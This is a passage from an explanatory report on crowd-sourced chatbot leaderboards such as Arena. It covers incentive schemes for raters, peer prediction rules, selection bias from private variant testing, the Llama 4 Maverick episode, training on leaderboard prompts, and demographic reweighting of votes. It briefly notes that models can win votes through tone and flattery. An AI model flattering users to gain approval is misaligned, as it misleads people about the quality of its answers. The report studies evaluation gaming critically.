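*Users as Annotators* (2025) adapts the idea to unpaid users. It proposes generating the two answers with models known to differ in ability and treating a user's preference for the stronger model's answers as a sign that the user's votes are reliable. The developer can then filter or weight those votes before training on them. A single vote is weak evidence of a user's reliability because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, and most voters on a public site cast only a few votes. Using this check on a leaderboard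 would also be circular, because people who agreed with the existing ranking would gain more influence over the next one.

### A bonus for passing or pay in proportion

Once a vendor has a check, it has to decide how the result affects pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues study this with a standard economic model of an employer and a worker whose effort the employer can't see. The company offers a contract, and the rater then chooses her attention rate a. If her pay is w, the two sides get

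rater: G(w) − E(a)

company: μ(a) − w

G is how much the rater values her pay. It rises more slowly as pay increases, which makes her averse to risk, so she would prefer a guaranteed $15 to an even chance of $10 or $20. E is the burden of her effort, and each further step towards perfect attention adds at least as much to it as the last. μ is the value of better data to the company, and it has diminishing returns.

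If the company could see the rater's attention rate a, it would choose the rate that benefits it most and pay her just enough to accept the job. But it sees only how many of n checks she passed, so her pay depends partly on luck, and she wants extra money for that risk. This extra money is roughly how much worse off the company is than if it could see a.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two simple contracts. With a threshold bonus, the rater gets base pay plus a fixed bonus if she passes enough checks. With linear pay, her earnings rise in proportion to the share of checks she passes. As n grows, the company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to

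threshold bonus: 1/√(n log n)

linear pay: 1/n

Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. With linear pay the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no contract can improve on that rate. A bonus might still work better when there are few checks, because the rates don't give the size of the shortfall for a particular n. If raters didn't mind risk, linear pay could reach the ideal with a single check.

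Adding golden questions improves the bonus slowly because raters respond to a more accurate test by taking less care. Suppose a rater needs 90 correct answers out of 100 golden questions, the score expected of someone who judges 80% of comparisons with care. If she judges 90% with care, she passes about 99% of the time. With 400 golden questions and a pass mark of 360, she can judge only 86% with care and still pass about 99% of the time. Luck affects her score less on a longer test, so she needs a smaller safety margin.

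Extra effort raises a rater's expected pay only if it could make the difference between passing and failing. The financial reward for a little more attention therefore follows a bell-shaped curve centred near the pass mark, and the curve narrows as n grows. She reduces her attention until saving more effort isn't worth the added risk of losing the bonus. Her distance above the pass mark then shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), so her risk of failing falls only slowly as n grows. If she could choose only among a few fixed levels of attention, the company's shortfall under a bonus would fall exponentially with n.

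A vendor that uses a bonus should therefore set the pass mark close to the attention rate it wants, not at the lowest rate it would tolerate. Liu, Cai and colleagues see an advantage in this behaviour because the pass mark, unlike linear pay, lets the company roughly control how attentive a rater is.

Better checks improve both contracts. Each check supplies an amount of statistical information equal to

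k² / (1 − k²a²)

where k is c for an expert check and 1 − d for a repeated comparison. At an attention rate of 0.9, the expert check with c = 0.25 supplies 0.066 and the repeated comparison with d = 0.1 supplies 2.36. It would take about 36 expert checks to match one repeated comparison.

Liu, Wang and colleagues support these results with proofs and simulations, but they did not pay real raters under the two contracts. Their model assumes that careless votes are random, so it doesn't cover raters who pass a consistency check by following a fixed rule.

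### Paying raters according to other raters' answers

Peer prediction doesn't require experts or known answers. The simplest version pays a rater when she agrees with another rater on the same comparison. This encourages honesty if her own preference makes her expect the other rater to share it. But if she knows that most people disagree with her, she has a reason to hide her preference, just as she would if she were penalized for disagreeing.

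Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to remove this pressure towards the majority view. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of others will give each answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose raters predict that 30% will choose B, but 40% do. Choosing B then earns ln(40/30) = 0.29, and choosing A earns ln(60/70) = −0.15, although A is still more popular. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

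The method relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about everyone else's. A rater who prefers B usually expects B to be more popular than someone who prefers A would expect. She therefore thinks the group will underestimate B's popularity, so she expects to earn more by answering B. Under Prelec's assumptions, raters maximize their expected payment by answering honestly, even if they believe they are in the minority.

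Experiments with real participants support the method, but they used questions whose answers researchers could check, which isn't possible for a preference between two chatbots. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items were invented. The rule heavily penalised people who claimed to know invented items, and paying participants by the rule made their answers more truthful. The method also improved accuracy in the 2011 incentive experiment described earlier. However, it requires asking raters in every comparison what they think others prefer, which could influence their own votes.

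### The bonus-penalty rule

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a rule that asks each rater only for a comparison. To pay a rater who compared A with B, the vendor:

1. picks a third output, C;
2. finds another rater who compared C with B, and a third who compared C with A;
3. pays the rater according to how well her choice fits the other two votes.

If she chose A, she gains a point when C beat B and loses one when B beat C. She also gains a point when A beat C and loses one when C beat A. If she chose B, these gains and losses are reversed.

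| Vote on C and B | Vote on C and A | Pay for choosing A | Pay for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | +2 | −2 |
| C | C | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | C | −2 | +2 |

The rater earns the full 2 points when the other votes form a chain that supports her choice. If she chose A over B, for example, votes for A over C and for C over B would support her. Adding 2 to every payment would ensure that nobody loses money.

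Suppose A is ln 3 stronger than B, so that raters choose A 75% of the time, and C is halfway between them. A then beats C in 63.4% of votes, and C beats B equally often. Choosing A earns 0.634 − 0.366 = 0.268 from each of the two other votes, or about +0.54 in total, and choosing B earns about −0.54. An honest and attentive rater chooses A three-quarters of the time, so she earns 0.27 per comparison on average. A rater who flips a coin earns nothing on average, so the rule also rewards attention.

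Individual payments are noisy, however. After 100 such comparisons, the rater who flips a coin would still earn more than the careful one about one time in ten. Raters who dislike risk would want some extra pay for this, as they would under the contracts above.

Chen, Feng and Yu proved that if everyone else votes honestly, each rater does best by voting honestly too. The proof assumes that a rater has only her own preference to go on, so before she reads the answers, she has no reason to think that model A is stronger than model B. If she then prefers A's answer, that is evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so she should expect a third model, C, to do better against B than against A. Raters also earn more by all voting honestly than by all following the same rule and ignoring their own preferences. If all raters reversed their votes, they would earn as much as honest raters, but they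 have no particular reason to do so.

The proof covers the Bradley-Terry model and any other model with this property: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. The rule also requires related comparisons, which can make the set of pairs up to six times as large. On a public site where each user types a new prompt and sees two answers, the operator would have to generate at least one more answer and find other people to judge it.

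Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on 249 people's existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by calculating what each person would have earned. More than 75% would have received a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about 50% with random answers. To limit differences in taste, the main test included only women aged 30 to 49 from similar parts of Japan who had spent more than five minutes on the task. Since the rule did not determine anyone's actual pay, the test can't show how raters would behave if it did.

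### When raters know what others prefer

The rule stops working as intended when a rater knows the majority's view. Suppose she consistently prefers B but knows that most raters prefer A. In the example above, she loses 0.54 on average by voting honestly and gains 0.54 by voting for A. The proof doesn't cover her case, because it assumes that all raters' votes come from the same underlying strengths and differ only by chance.

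Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with phone buyers, some of whom want the newest features while others want a cheap, stable phone. A buyer from one group whose pay depends on two buyers from the other may gain by misreporting. Chen, Feng and Yu consider the assumption of shared strengths reasonable for chatbot answers, since they expect wide agreement on quality. Their expectation seems plausible for factual accuracy, but much less so for length, tone and agreement with the user.

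Even raters with ordinary tastes can profit from knowing the favourite. In the example, someone who always votes for A earns 0.54 per comparison, twice what an honest voter earns. Raters who do this work every day may well learn which kinds of answer are popular. Voting for those answers would widen the gaps between models, as it does under penalties for disagreement.

Raters can also score well by voting on a feature that everyone can see, such as length. Suppose that all raters pick the longer answer and that C's length falls between A's and B's. The three votes then always form a chain, so each rater earns the full 2 points without reading anything. Honest votes form a chain less often because people's judgments vary.

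A newer rule, from Chen, Feng and colleagues' *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), goes back to paying for simple agreement. Each rater ranks several outputs, gaining a point for every pair that another rater put in the same order and losing one for every pair the other rater put in the opposite order. They prove that raters do best by answering honestly if no output is a known favourite beforehand and each rater is more likely to perceive the true order of a pair than the reverse. The result allows some raters to be more accurate than others. The rule needs no third output, but at least two people have to judge each pair.

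The rule has the same weakness when raters know which answer is the favourite. If 75% of raters choose A, voting for A earns +0.5 on average and voting for B earns −0.5, whatever the rater thinks. Chen, Feng and colleagues also warn that the rule works less well when raters can coordinate on an irrelevant cue, as when reviewers rank work by its authors' institutions. They suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that raters can't agree in advance on a fixed ranking. Shuffling is harmless, but rephrasing an answer changes its tone and length, which may be part of what the vendor wants raters to judge.

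This rule has also been tested only on existing sushi rankings. Random swaps in a person's ranking lowered her calculated payment, as they should. If the theory's assumptions are true, real rankings should also have an advantage over random ones at every level of payment, but in this test they did not.

### Combining peer prediction with a bonus

A threshold bonus can make dishonesty profitable even under a peer prediction rule that normally rewards honesty. Most such rules guarantee only that honest answers earn the most on average, but a rater who needs to reach a threshold cares about her chance of scoring high enough. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in Peer Truth Serum, a rule that pays more for agreeing on a rare answer.

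Suppose raters may reject both outputs and do so 20% of the time. When two raters reject the same pair, the payment is 1/0.2 = 5 points, the highest available. A rater who always answers "both are bad" gets 5 points whenever the other rater rejects both, or 20% of the time. An honest rater gets 5 points less often, because she also has to dislike both outputs herself. The honest rater earns more on average, but if the vendor pays a bonus only for reaching 5 points, the dishonest rater is more likely to win it.

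Zhang and colleagues propose a rule called enforced agreement for questions with two possible answers. The vendor decides in advance how many times each answer should appear in a rater's work. If she gives one answer too often, the vendor picks the extras at random and switches them to the other answer before comparing her work with another rater's. She therefore gains nothing by overusing the more common answer, and honesty gives her the best chance of reaching any threshold, as long as raters' answers are positively correlated.

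When answers appear in random order, a vendor could require each rater to choose "first" and "second" equally often, so that always clicking the first answer would no longer pay. This requirement would not stop a rater who votes for whichever answer she expects to be popular, because her votes would already be split about evenly. The 2026 agreement rule can be combined with a threshold bonus when its assumptions hold, because honesty then improves the whole distribution of possible payments, not only the average.

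### Raters who want to change the result

All of these payment rules assume that raters want money and have no stake in which model wins. Chen, Feng and Yu explicitly exclude raters who misreport to distort a ranking. Such a rater might accept lower pay in exchange for more influence over the ranking.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses false reporting through how the developer combines raters' votes, rather than how it pays for them. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters report. A looser version allows at most a small gain from misreporting.

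Suppose three raters think A should lead B by 0, 40 and 100 points, and the developer averages their reports. Honest reports give a lead of 47 points, but the third rater can raise it to 100 by reporting 260. If the developer uses the median instead, the lead stays at 40 points however much she exaggerates. But the median also ignores how strongly she prefers A when she reports honestly, so the developer loses some accurate information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in training, where protecting against strategic raters makes the final model somewhat worse.

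## What platform operators, developers and unpaid voters stand to gain

Rules that tie pay to careful voting can't influence voters on a public leaderboard, who are unpaid and can leave whenever they like. Arena and the model developers have much more at stake. Arena sells services to the developers it ranks, and those developers decide which of their models get a public score.

### Why people vote for free

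Arena's voters get free use of many models, including some not yet available elsewhere. Arena tells them that their feedback on unreleased models can influence "which models move forward". Scale AI makes a similar offer on SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard. A Scale product manager says in Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that contributors are unpaid and see taking part as a perk, because access to the same models typically costs hundreds of dollars a month.

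Arena voters keep this access even if they vote carelessly. The Berkeley students took three to five minutes to check two answers properly, but a voter who does the same has almost no influence on the rankings. In November 2026, the average model on Arena's text leaderboard had about 43,000 votes, so one more win against an equally strong opponent would raise its score by less than a hundredth of a point.

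Arena also gives people a reason to vote when they have no preference, because they have to vote to find out which models they have been talking to. If a tenth of all votes were random clicks of this kind, a 70-point lead would shrink to about 63 points.

An unpaid voter usually asked the question because she wanted an answer, so she has probably read at least one of the two answers. She can also leave without voting, as most visitors do. Since nobody pays her to agree with anyone, she has no reason to hide an unpopular preference. Her likely faults are rushing and missing errors, and an operator can do little about either without somehow rewarding care.

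### Sites that pay for votes

Yupp opened in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, led by the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025), users typed a prompt, saw answers from two or more of over 500 models, and earned credits for saying which they liked and why, with more credits for better feedback. They could spend the credits on using the models further or exchange them for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a reporter's account of trying the site, describes it as "part chatbot playground, part paid survey site".

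A preference has no correct answer, so a site that pays for better feedback has to reward some visible sign of quality, and its users will learn to produce that sign. For example, if longer explanations earned more, people would write longer ones, whether or not they had read the answers more closely.

Payment can also change the prompts voters write. Voters on a free site bring questions they want answered. Someone who comes for the credits needs a prompt only to cast a vote, and may type the first thing that comes to mind. The ranking would then reflect how well models answer throwaway questions.

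Yupp recorded its evaluations on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. This protects a vote against later tampering, but it can't show that the voter was paying attention, and it doesn't remove conflicts of interest among the site's owners. Yupp's investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Google's Gemini was one of the models it offered.

Yupp shut down in March 2026. ChainCatcher's *The AI model evaluation platform Yupp will cease operations* reports that its chief executive announced users had 15 days to download their data. Failory, a newsletter about start-ups, says Yupp had 1.3 million users, who supplied millions of preferences a month. It attributes the closure to developers turning to specialists with doctorates for feedback, and to users who enjoyed comparing models at first but then wanted one that simply worked. Neither explanation involves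 the quality of the votes, so Yupp's failure is little evidence about whether paying a crowd makes its judgments better or worse.

### Voters who want a particular winner

Most voters don't care who wins, but a few people with a strong interest in the result could affect the ranking. Suppose voters split evenly between a model and its opponents, except for an organised group that casts 2% of the votes in the model's matchups and always picks it. The model's win rate rises to 51%, a gain of 7 rating points, which would have closed the gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. If the models' scores were far apart, a group this small would barely affect a model's position.

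LMArena (2025) says it uses software to detect malicious users and automated visitors, limits daily votes from each internet address, removes prompts that recur too often, and delays publication so that staff can deal with problems. It also planned to add statistical checks and optional accounts. Each defence has a drawback. For example, a limit per address can shut out honest voters who share an office connection, and accounts discourage the casual visitors the site depends on.

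### How Arena earns its money

Chatbot Arena began on donations and grants, including some from Andreessen Horowitz and from Kaggle, Google's data science platform (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The founders promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disadvantage any developer. When the project became a company in April 2025, LMArena said it had not "fully worked out the business model", but it knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations.

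Arena started selling a service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. The service gives developers and other businesses detailed reports based on the votes, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. By June 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December figure, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

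The company presents its independence as part of what it offers. 凤凰网's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the October funding, quotes the company's announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method, whether commercial, open or unreleased, and to rank public models "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised flexible prices for nonprofits and developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

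Arena would be unwise to raise a customer's score outright. Developers pay for its evaluations largely because other people trust them, so getting caught would damage the whole business. Its pricing creates a less obvious conflict. Customers pay according to how many battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when they test more, as the research firm Sacra points out. A strict limit on how many unreleased models a developer may try would therefore reduce Arena's income. Without such a limit, Arena can apply the same method to every model and still let some developers make many more attempts than others.

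Outsiders can't check Arena's neutrality by recomputing the scores, because it releases only a fraction of its votes. In May 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from that July. The released votes can reveal only large errors, though Arena still maintained in April 2026 that anyone could use them to audit the leaderboard.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

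A developer often ends a project with several candidate models that differ in their final training. Each may be slightly better at different tasks. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company's testing policy, the developer can try them out on voters first:

1. Arena adds each candidate to its battles under a separate code name.
2. Voters compare it with other models until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it.
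3. Arena gives the developer the results privately and removes the candidate from the site.
4. The developer chooses which candidate to release. Arena lists a model on the leaderboard only if it is already publicly available or the developer has publicly committed to releasing it within two weeks of the score.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for such candidates in a sample of battles they collected between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard raised Meta's total to 43. They found none from university laboratories. They also noticed that versions of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 and 21 November 2024, with OpenAI briefly first in between, and inferred that Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

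Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Cohere would benefit from rules that limit larger rivals, and Arena benefits from convincing people that its rules are sound.

Arena denied favouring any developer. It said that all developers could test as many variants as its system had room for, that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants, which the older rules apparently allowed without saying so. A small laboratory might therefore not have known about the practice, although large companies also have more candidate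 models to test.

### How much luck can add

Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model and each receives about 1,200 votes with a winner. Each copy's score then has a standard error of roughly 10 points, meaning that chance typically moves it about that far from the truth. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the expected error is no longer zero. It is

σ · e(N)

where σ is the standard error, N is the number of copies, and e(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal curve. This is *selection bias*, an error that arises because the published result is not a fair sample of the results obtained.

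| Copies tested | e(N) | Gain with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

The gain rises slowly with the number of copies, because each additional copy is less likely to beat the luckiest one so far. It also shrinks once the model is public, because the luck that raised the copy's score doesn't carry over to new votes. If Arena pools new votes with the old ones, the 15-point gain from ten copies falls to about 6 points after 2,000 new votes and to less than 2 after 10,000. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the gain immediately.

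Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as fresh votes arrive. The formula gives nearly the same number, so Arena's estimate is reasonable for luck alone. If 35% of votes are ties, each counted as half a win, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 5 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical copies gains about 11.5 points.

Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger effect in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but a May 2025 version of the paper gives two inconsistent figures. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Testing more variants can't reduce the expected gain unless their scores are also closer together. By the formula, the first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second requires a standard deviation of 27.

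Arena objected that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily and that the results did not come from Arena's data. This is a good objection to the size of the simulated gain, because the assumed spread determines it, but the simulation still illustrates the mechanism correctly.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena, which gives the lower score as 1,054, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right, because with intervals of about 21 points either way, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points more than a quarter of the time. The test therefore revealed no fault in the scoring, but Singh and colleagues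 were right that a second attempt helps, since a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

### When the best variant really is more popular

Developers test different variants of a model, since they have little reason to test identical copies. Some variants appeal to voters more than others. Singh and colleagues also tested two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so at least part of it probably reflected a real difference in their appeal to voters.

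If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and each measurement has a standard error of σ, the highest measured score will exceed the average variant by e(N)·√(τ² + σ²). The part that survives fresh votes is

e(N) · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

If ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score is measured with a standard error of 10, the winner appears 34 points better than average. About 7 of those points are luck and will disappear with more votes. The other 28 or so will remain because voters do prefer that variant.

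Arena's estimate of 11 points excludes this lasting gain, which Arena considers a benefit. In its reply, Arena argues that the site "helps providers identify their best models" and that any substantial rise in a score must come from a better model. Elsewhere, Arena calls it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

When a developer tests several variants and releases the most popular one, the ranking still correctly shows which released model voters like best, but it can mislead readers who want to know which company builds better models. Suppose one developer's variants average 1,400 and another's average 1,415. The first tests ten and releases one with a true score of 1,428, while the second releases its only candidate at 1,415. The first developer ranks higher because it had ten attempts to find what voters like.

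The variant voters prefer may not be the most accurate. If ten variants have the same factual knowledge but differ in length, warmth and willingness to agree, voters will favor the one with the most appealing manner, and its advantage will last. Arena's style adjustment removes some of the reward for length and formatting, but a model can also win votes through tone and flattery. Private testing therefore lets a developer quickly find raters' biases without having to understand them.

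### Training on the voters' questions

Battles also provide developers with data. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, and Arena shares conversations from private tests to help developers improve. More variants bring in more prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of prompts Cohere collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

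Old prompts are useful to developers because people keep asking the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. A developer with one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's test and can learn what kinds of question to expect in the rest.

To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model three times, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

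| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Lead over Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data improves results on prompts like Arena's without making a model better in general.

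Arena replied that ArenaHard differs from the leaderboard because its prompts are fixed and no human judges the answers. The difference matters because the versions trained on Arena data may have learned a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a test can rank ordinary models well and still overrate one trained on very similar prompts.

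The comparison with MMLU is also a limited check on whether the gain was specific to Arena, because a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect better writing or explaining, which is much of what Arena's voters judge. Open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better check. A leading company probably has plenty of data from its own chatbot's users, so its models would gain less from Arena's prompts than this small model did. The experiment makes it very plausible that leaderboard data helps a model rank higher, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much higher.

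### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

In April 2025, it emerged that Arena's voters had been judging a different version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from the one Meta had released. Meta had customised the leaderboard model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to optimise for human preference, according to a statement from Arena reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the publicly downloadable version, and announced that it would change its rules.

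New votes would not have fixed this score, because they would only have measured the customised model's popularity more precisely. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

LMArena revised its policy in May 2025, and the version that Arena dated April 2026 goes further in some respects:

| Rule | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of private variants | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
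| Withdrawing an unreleased model | Allowed | Allowed |
| Score marked as provisional after private testing | Only if more than 10 variants ran in parallel | Whenever votes came from before the release |
| Fresh votes needed to remove the mark | 2,000 | "Enough", with no number |
| Listing a score before the model's release | Not allowed | Allowed if the developer confirms in writing that the two models are identical |

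Under the 2026 rules, Arena removes a model listed before release if the released version differs, until voters have evaluated it again. The developer must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. These rules directly address what happened with Maverick. However, Arena still relies on the developer's word at the start, and a company could comply fully while giving its public model the same crowd-pleasing manner.

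The provisional mark deals with luck. Extending it to every privately tested model was an improvement, because a developer who tests ten variants gains nearly as much from luck as one who tests eleven. Replacing the 2,000-vote threshold with "enough" votes made the rule harder for outsiders to check.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made two main proposals, to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer may test, for example to three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither. Publishing every score would show readers how selective a developer had been, but it would also reveal unfinished products to competitors, and some companies might move their testing elsewhere. A smaller step would be to publish only the number of variants tested for each released model. Readers could use that number and the standard error to estimate how much of a new model's lead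 is likely to be luck.

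## Choosing and reweighting the raters, prompts and pairings

A developer that tests ten variants and publishes the luckiest is selecting among scores, and the votes behind each score are also a selection. They come from visitors to the site, concern the prompts those visitors typed, and leave out everyone who closed the page without choosing. The operator also decides which models to pair. Any of these selections can move a model up or down the ranking, even if every vote is careful and honest.

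### Reweighting two groups of raters

Suppose younger raters prefer model X to model Y 80% of the time, and older raters prefer it 30% of the time. If 70% of the raters are young, X wins

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

of the votes, a lead of about 108 points. If only 40% are young, X wins 50% and the models tie. Both results correctly describe the people who voted. The score becomes misleading when someone uses it to describe a different mix of people.

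An analyst who knows the mix in the population can correct for this. Suppose she has 700 votes from younger raters and 300 from older ones, but the population is 40% young and 60% old. *Poststratification* takes three steps:

1. Split the votes by group.
2. Work out X's win rate in each group, which is 560 out of 700 (80%) and 90 out of 300 (30%).
3. Multiply each rate by the group's share of the population and add the results: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

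*Inverse-probability weighting* gives more weight to votes from kinds of people who were less likely to end up in the sample. Younger raters make up 70% of the sample and 40% of the population, so each of their votes counts as 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. Each older rater's vote counts as 0.6/0.3 = 2. X's 560 votes from younger raters count as 320 and its 90 votes from older raters count as 180, for a total of 500 out of 1,000. The analyst can use these weights directly in a Bradley-Terry fit, which is convenient when there are hundreds of models.

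The two methods give the same result here because there are only two groups. With many traits, some combinations have few or no raters, so the analyst needs a statistical model. Poststratification uses a model of how preferences vary with the traits, and inverse-probability weighting uses a model of who takes part.

Averaging win rates can give a different result from averaging rating leads. An 80% win rate is a lead of 241 points, and a 30% win rate is a deficit of 147. Averaging those in a 40:60 mix puts X ahead by 8 points, although the weighted votes split evenly, because a lopsided preference counts for more in log-odds than in votes.

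Weighting reduces precision. By the usual rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted votes carry about as much information as 700 unweighted ones. If older raters had cast only 20 of the 1,000 votes, each would count as 30 votes, and the whole set would carry about as much information as 55 unweighted votes. If older raters had cast none, weighting could not recover their preferences.

Weights also correct only for recorded traits. Suppose 100 of the 300 older votes came from computer hobbyists, who chose X 60% of the time, and the other 200 came from people who chose it 15% of the time. If hobbyists make up a tenth of older people, X's true win rate in the population is about 44%, so Y leads by 44 rating points. An analyst who weighted by age alone would still report a tie.

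### What is known about public voters

Correcting Arena's scores this way requires knowing who votes, but the public records contain little about the voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026) studied a log of about 1.8 million battles that the site's operators released in August 2024. Each entry gives the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, some labels for its content, and a scrambled identifier based on the voter's internet address. The log doesn't give the voter's age, country or occupation.

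Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split more recent Arena votes by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated the chance that two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would favour different models. The chance was 42 to 47% for the five most disputed pairs, and presumably lower for most others. In one of the five, several non-English groups strongly preferred Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to Anthropic's Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall. These differences may reflect ability as well as taste, since a model may lose votes in Polish because it writes poor Polish.

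*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

There is less evidence on raters' occupations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes Arena's users as leaning towards software developers and points to a released set of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. This is suggestive, but it is not a survey of users' occupations. If the description is right, it probably affects the ranking, since Scale AI reports from its own leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, that profession significantly affects how models rank and that software engineers and non-experts prefer different families of models for coding.

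### Rankings from recruited samples

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by recruiting raters whose traits they know. For the HUMAINE leaderboard, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, in 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Each person chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, and picked an overall winner or declared a tie. Participants earned £9 an hour.

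Their statistical model gives each of 28 AI models a baseline strength, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. It pulls the adjustments towards zero when their data are weak. The last step averages the adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population, and adds the result to the baseline. This is poststratification applied to strengths instead of win rates. Petrova and colleagues describe the population shares as census data, but neither country's census includes a question about party, so the political weights must come from some other estimate.

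Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters and ranked first overall.

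Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were so close in strength that a tiny change could move them several places. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so noise should have affected ethnicity roughly as much as age. The gap between 1.3 and 2.8 places is therefore probably due to age or something associated with it, such as experience with chatbots. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to samples like this one and benefits if buyers think they need such samples.

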